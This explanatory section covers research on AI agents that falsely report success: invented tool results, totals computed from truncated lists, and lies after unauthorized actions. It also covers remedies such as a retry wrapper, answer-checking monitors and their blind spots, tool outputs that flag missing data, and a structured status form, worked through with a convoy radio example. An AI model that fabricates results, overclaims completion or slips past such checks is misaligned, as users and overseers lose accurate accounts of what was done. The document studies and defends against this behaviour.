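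The web page *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which some prompts apparently called for a tool that the model didn't have. Earlier models often wrote out an invented tool call and its result, as if a shell or a database had run. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing things in 26.0% of these cases and Mythos Preview in 84.8%, usually by saying that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative. In the remaining 15% or so of Mythos Preview's cases, a user could still receive an invented result for an action that no software had carried out.

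## What reduces false success reports

Invented tool results and truncated lists can both lead an agent to report success falsely, but they need different remedies. Comparing the report with the tool responses would expose an invented result, because nothing in the responses supports it. The same comparison would miss a total calculated from a truncated list, because that total agrees with the responses. Catching that error requires checking the system again or having the tool mark its list as incomplete.

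### Checking before sending again

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put a small program, a wrapper, between the agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper tests the postcondition and repeats the call only if the test shows that the action didn't happen. The test returns true, false or unknown. It should return unknown when the readable state settles nothing, for example because a database may still be showing old data. Here is their algorithm, reworded and with line numbers:

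```
 1  send(order, key)
 2  repeat up to N times:
 3      reply = read_reply()
 4      if reply is a clear success:    return "success"
 5      if reply is a clear failure:    return "failure"
 6      pause
 7      result = test(current_state)
 8      if result is true:              return "success"
 9      if result is unknown:           go to the next round
10      if result is false:             send(order, key)
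11  return "failure"
```

Suppose the wrapper handles the order to Unit 11. Line 1 sends the order with an idempotency key, and line 3 reads the reply. A clear success or failure would end the work in line 4 or 5, but after a timeout the wrapper pauses in line 6 to give a slow action time to appear. Line 7 then looks up the route in the unit's navigation system. If the new route is there, line 8 returns success without resending the order. If the old route is still there, line 10 resends the order with the same key. If the system can't be reached, line 9 starts another round without sending anything.

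The algorithm can return a firm answer that the evidence doesn't support.

| What happened | Printed algorithm returns | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The last test gave "unknown" and no rounds remain | Failure | Unknown |
| The last test gave "false", the wrapper sent again and no rounds remain | Failure | Unknown until the wrapper reads the new reply |
| The service did half the work and returned a success code | Success | Unknown until the wrapper runs the test |

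If Unit 11 did receive the order, line 11 creates a false failure report when it turns "unknown" into "failure". The agent may then make a new call. The wrapper builds its key from the agent, the action, the content and a time period, so the new call has the same key only if it falls in the same period.

The unread reply matters because the experiments allowed only one retry (*N* = 1), so the printed algorithm can never return success after a retry that worked. The software used in the experiments may have differed from the printed version.

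To fix these faults, the wrapper should run the test even after a success code, read the reply to its last attempt, and return "unknown" if neither a reply nor a test shows whether the action succeeded. It should also pass "unknown" results to the model, which received no reports of unresolved states in the experiments.

The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high, and other faults became more common too. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate effect. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect.

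| Task | Fault level | Without wrapper | With wrapper | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues write that the reduction is significant in all settings, but two of their six *p*-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rate fell in every setting, so the wrapper probably helped in those two as well. With 25 runs, though, a single run changes a rate by four percentage points.

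The comparison also used a weak baseline, because the agent without the wrapper was instructed to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. Li tested the same check-first rule on agents without those instructions. With the rule, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and it stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of these models already checked before repeating a call, so the wrapper made little difference.

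In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checked but never resent. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the agent without a wrapper. Most of the gain therefore came from checking, at least in this simulator.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues didn't measure what the agent told its user. At the high fault level, all 25 wrapped runs of the customer task counted as successful, although five had a duplicate effect. Preventing duplicates should prevent some false reports, because Li's agents reported "completed" in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. But an agent that avoids every duplicate can still claim that an order arrived when it didn't.

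Li also tested simpler measures. Adding five sentences of advice to the prompt, including a reminder that a timeout doesn't mean failure, lowered the duplicate rate of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 40% to 32% but had no effect on GPT-6 Sol or Opus 5.5. Documentation had a larger effect. When Li removed all statements about delays and out-of-date readings from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% in matched runs. A programmer who knows that sent messages take two minutes to appear in a folder should therefore write that in the tool's description.

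### Checking the answer against the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that combines ordinary code with a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of their agents. Once an error has appeared in a run, the Monitor reviews each further step and can add up to five instructions, for instance to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. It also applies four tests to the final answer:

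- **Recalculation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it from the rows that the tools returned and objects if the answer differs.
- **Grounding.** Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
- **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
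- **Drift.** The second model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

An objection doesn't block the answer. The agent can revise it once and submit it again, so a mistaken objection does less harm.

An early version asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model had no correct answer to compare against, much like the judges in Advani's study that missed false successes. Code can at least check whether a number appears in the tool outputs.

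The next table shows the results for all faulted runs, with a separate row for partial success.

| Outcome | No Monitor | Monitor without the drift test | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated after partial success | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The full Monitor reduced fabrication by more than a third overall but by only about a sixth after partial success. One reason is that it starts only after an error, and a truncated result looks like a success. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial success, the Monitor never acted.

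Even if the tests had run, they would also have missed many of these answers. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 after reading half the rows would have passed, because recalculating from those rows gives $32,000 again. The Monitor compares the report with the response *r*, but here the error is that *r* differs from the true state *S′*.

The Monitor also has drawbacks. It called the second model an average of 6.4 times per run, in runs where the agent took about 11 steps. It rejected some correct answers because its recalculation was based on a misinterpretation of certain tasks. With the Monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

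These tests suit questions with numerical answers better than reports of actions. "All units informed" contains no number, so the Monitor would return it for restatement. If the agent then wrote "12 units informed", the claim would pass the grounding test as long as 12 appeared somewhere in the tool outputs. A Monitor for messages would have to check for an acknowledgment from each unit the agent claims to have informed, and here it would find acknowledgments from only nine of the twelve.

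The honesty instruction from the same study lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers fell only from 45.6% to 44.9%. As the previous section described, it helped with visible errors such as refusals but not with partial data that agents took to be complete.

### Warnings about suspicious results

A program can also examine a tool's result before the agent uses it. Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitor learns from fault-free runs which rules a tool's results always follow, for example that prices are positive or that a flight number in the reply matches the one in the request. If a new result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result unchanged but adds a warning and a list of tools that might supply the same information, both of which the agent can ignore.

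On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without these warnings and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them. Of the paired runs, 62 succeeded only with the warnings and seven only without them.

The list of alternative tools seems to produce most of the gain. In a follow-up with two models, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every tool result, with or without the list.

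| What the agent received | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 |
| Warning only | 30 |
| Warning and list of other tools | 43 |

If a warning reads only "check this", the agent still has to work out how. For Unit 10, "The relay has no route, but the satellite terminal can reach this unit" would be more useful than "This result may be unreliable".

The Outcome Monitor can detect only violations of rules it has learned. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on faults modelled on real incidents, it detected about 46% of them, and its warnings didn't raise the task completion rate. It caught none of the eight truncated results in either model's runs. A directory that lists only ten of twelve units may not break any rule, because each entry looks normal. The experiments also measured whether the task was completed, not whether the final report was true.

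For incomplete lists, the better remedy is probably a tool that states how much is missing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear wording in tool outputs. Clear wording cut the share of answers that overclaimed completeness from 62% to zero, while overclaims about scope fell to 8% and about uncertainty to 20%. Clear wording had little effect when a user asked for an identifier that the output didn't contain. In 94% of those cases, agents still presented a different identifier as the one requested.

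The convoy directory could therefore return "10 of 12 units shown" above its list. It can do this only if it has the total, but a service that cuts results off at a page limit often does. The agent would then see that the list is incomplete, which the Monitor and the Outcome Monitor can't work out from the list itself.

### A report form with room for doubt

The form of an agent's report can affect whether the agent mentions a failure it has seen. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. The models answered an ordinary prompt, a prompt with an honesty instruction, or a prompt that required four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION. People graded all 3,600 answers.

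| Answers with | Ordinary prompt | Honesty instruction | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful content | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The form also gave more consistent results across models than the instruction. The false success rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.5% with the instruction, but never exceeded 2% with the form.

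The 22.8% includes tasks in which the user demanded a definite choice or asked the agent to hide the failure, so it doesn't describe ordinary conversations. For the first three models tested, false success reached 85% when the user forced a choice but was close to zero when the user applied no pressure. The form therefore mostly prevented false claims that pressure from users would otherwise have caused. A staff officer who insists on a yes or no can apply the same pressure.

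The study also includes no partial successes or working tools, so it can't show whether the form makes agents doubt successful actions. It doesn't separate the form's effect from the effects of the wording and rules that came with it. Graders could recognise the form's four fields, and Zhu, Xie and colleagues report no second grading to check the first.

A second test gave mixed results. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of unauthorized actions and the lies that follow them, used a paraphrase of the form. In one set of episodes, the paraphrase lowered the rate of lying reports from 76% to 30% for Muse and from 84% to 63% for Gemma-4, but the rate for gpt-oss was 68% without it and 73% with it. An agent can fill in the form falsely or leave a field empty, as Li's agents usually did with the field for uncertain operations after they had caused a duplicate.

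A fixed list of statuses makes it harder to give a vague answer. In a sample form from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, the agent must choose between `verified_complete`, `pending_verification` and `escalated`, and describe the tool's actual response in a separate field. That list has no status for a plain failure or for an action that may have taken effect, so orders sent over a poor link need a slightly longer list.

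| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A reply or a check shows that the postcondition holds |
| Failed | A reply or a check shows that the action did not take effect |
| Partly done | Some parts have taken effect, and the report names them |
| Pending | The reply is not due until a stated time |
| Unknown | The reply is overdue, or no reply can come |

Each entry should also record the time of its evidence. A report marked "pending" at 0600 should become "unknown" when the due time passes.

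### A link with no return path

Suppose a ship under radio silence can receive orders but can't answer before 1800. The wrapper's test has nothing to read, so it returns "unknown" in every round. The printed algorithm sends again only after "false", so it sends the order once and then returns "failure". If the link loses 10% of messages, the ship receives 90% of these orders, but the wrapper reports all of them as failures.

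An idempotency key still prevents duplicate actions, because the ship's own equipment checks it. The headquarters can therefore send three copies with the same key, and if losses are independent, at least one arrives in 99.9% of cases. The headquarters can't tell from the key whether any copy arrived, so the key makes resending safe but isn't grounds for reporting the action as done.

Neither monitor can establish whether the ship has the order. A check of the final answer could reject "the ship has acknowledged", since no tool returned an acknowledgment. An Outcome Monitor can't find a broken rule until a tool returns a result, but its list of other tools might still help if it includes a second transmitter or a ship that can signal by lamp.

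The agent could ask a person, but that person's link may be no better. When the simulated operator never answered in one of Li's tests, the duplicate rate was 26%, no higher than the 28% when the operator did answer. The result doesn't show what those agents reported.

An honest entry for the ship would read: "Unknown. Sent at 0540, 0545 and 0550 with one key. Last contact at 2210 yesterday. No reply possible before 1800." The time of last contact shows how long ago headquarters last had evidence that the ship's radio worked. If someone has measured the link's reliability, the agent can add that about nine in ten messages get through.

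### When most entries say "unknown"

Honest reports can create a lot of follow-up work. In the earlier example, the link that loses 10% of messages each way leaves 190 of 1,000 orders unanswered. If an officer needs three minutes to follow up each one, that takes 9.5 hours. The link that loses 5% of orders and 40% of acknowledgments leaves 430 orders unanswered, which takes 21.5 hours.

Safe repetition removes most of these entries. If every order carries a key and the software sends it up to three times, the share with no answer falls to

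0.19³ ≈ 0.7%

on the link with equal losses and 0.43³ ≈ 8% on the other one. This leaves about 7 and 80 entries in 1,000. The estimate assumes independent losses, so it fails when a jammer blocks all three attempts. It also doesn't help with the silent ship, whose orders all stay unconfirmed until 1800.

The remaining entries need sorting by urgency, because a tired officer might miss an urgent one in a long alphabetical list. An overdue reply from a unit that is about to move should come before a reply that isn't due until the evening. Entries with the same cause can share a line, such as "Units 4 to 9: no contact since the relay failed at 0520".

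When some outcomes are unknown, a summary can also give the success rate as a range. In one test in *AgentEval* (2026), 23 of 30 records passed, two failed and five remained unknown, so the summary gives a pass rate between 76.7% (23/30) and 93.3% (28/30). A single figure of 76.7% would count the unknown records as failures, and 23 out of 25 would leave them out.

Agents could also overuse "unknown". An agent that marked every order "unknown" would never make a false success report, but the staff would have to check everything themselves. Each entry should therefore state the missing evidence and the next step. If a later check shows that an agent often wrote "unknown" when an acknowledgment was already in its history, the designer should treat that as a fault too. The experiments described here tested only agents, so tests with people are needed to find out how many accurate "unknown" entries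 a staff can handle before it starts to ignore them.

### The correct report for the twelve units

The agent in the first example wrote "All units informed" after nine acknowledgments, an error, a timeout and a relay's "accepted for delivery". With some invented times, its report should have looked like this:

```
1  ORDER      Take the northern road. To Units 1-12. Status at 0600.
2  CONFIRMED  Units 1-9. Each radio desk repeated the new route.
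              Last acknowledgment 0548.
3  FAILED     Unit 10. Relay error at 0541: "no route to Unit 10".
4  UNKNOWN    Unit 11. Sent 0540, no reply. Last contact 0415.
5  PENDING    Unit 12. With the relay since 0541, reply due by 0630.
              Last contact 0502.
6  TOTAL      9 of 12 confirmed. If the error for Unit 10 is right,
              9 to 11 units have the new route.
7  NOT SHOWN  Whether the drivers have the order or have changed route.
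8  NEXT       Reach Unit 10 by another link. Call Unit 11.
              Ask Unit 12 to confirm if it is silent at 0630.
              Resend to Unit 11 only with key route-change-7-unit-11.
9  UPDATES    The radio watch has the open items for Units 10-12.
```

Line 1 gives the order and the report's time. Without the time, an officer reading the report at 0700 can't tell whether the entry for Unit 12 was made before or after the 0630 deadline.

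Line 2 gives the units and the kind of evidence. "Repeated the new route" is stronger evidence than "acknowledged" because a radio operator who misheard the order would probably have repeated the wrong route.

Line 3 quotes the error instead of interpreting it. The relay had no route to the unit, so resending the message through the same relay would probably fail.

Line 4 gives the times of the attempt and of the last contact, but doesn't record the order as missed. From these times, the officer can see that Unit 11 had already been silent for 85 minutes when the agent sent the order.

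Line 5 distinguishes Unit 12 from Unit 11 because the headquarters knows where its message went. If no reply arrives by 0630, the status changes to "unknown".

Line 6 gives the officer a total without hiding the doubt. The upper limit is 11 because it accepts the relay's error.

Line 7 limits the claim to the postcondition, so an officer who needs to know whether the convoy has turned north has to ask for different evidence.

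Line 8 gives each open case its own action. The key matters for Unit 11 because the first message may still arrive.

Line 9 covers replies that arrive after the agent stops running. The agent may write it only if a tool has confirmed that the radio watch accepted the open items. Otherwise the line should read "Nobody is assigned to update this report."
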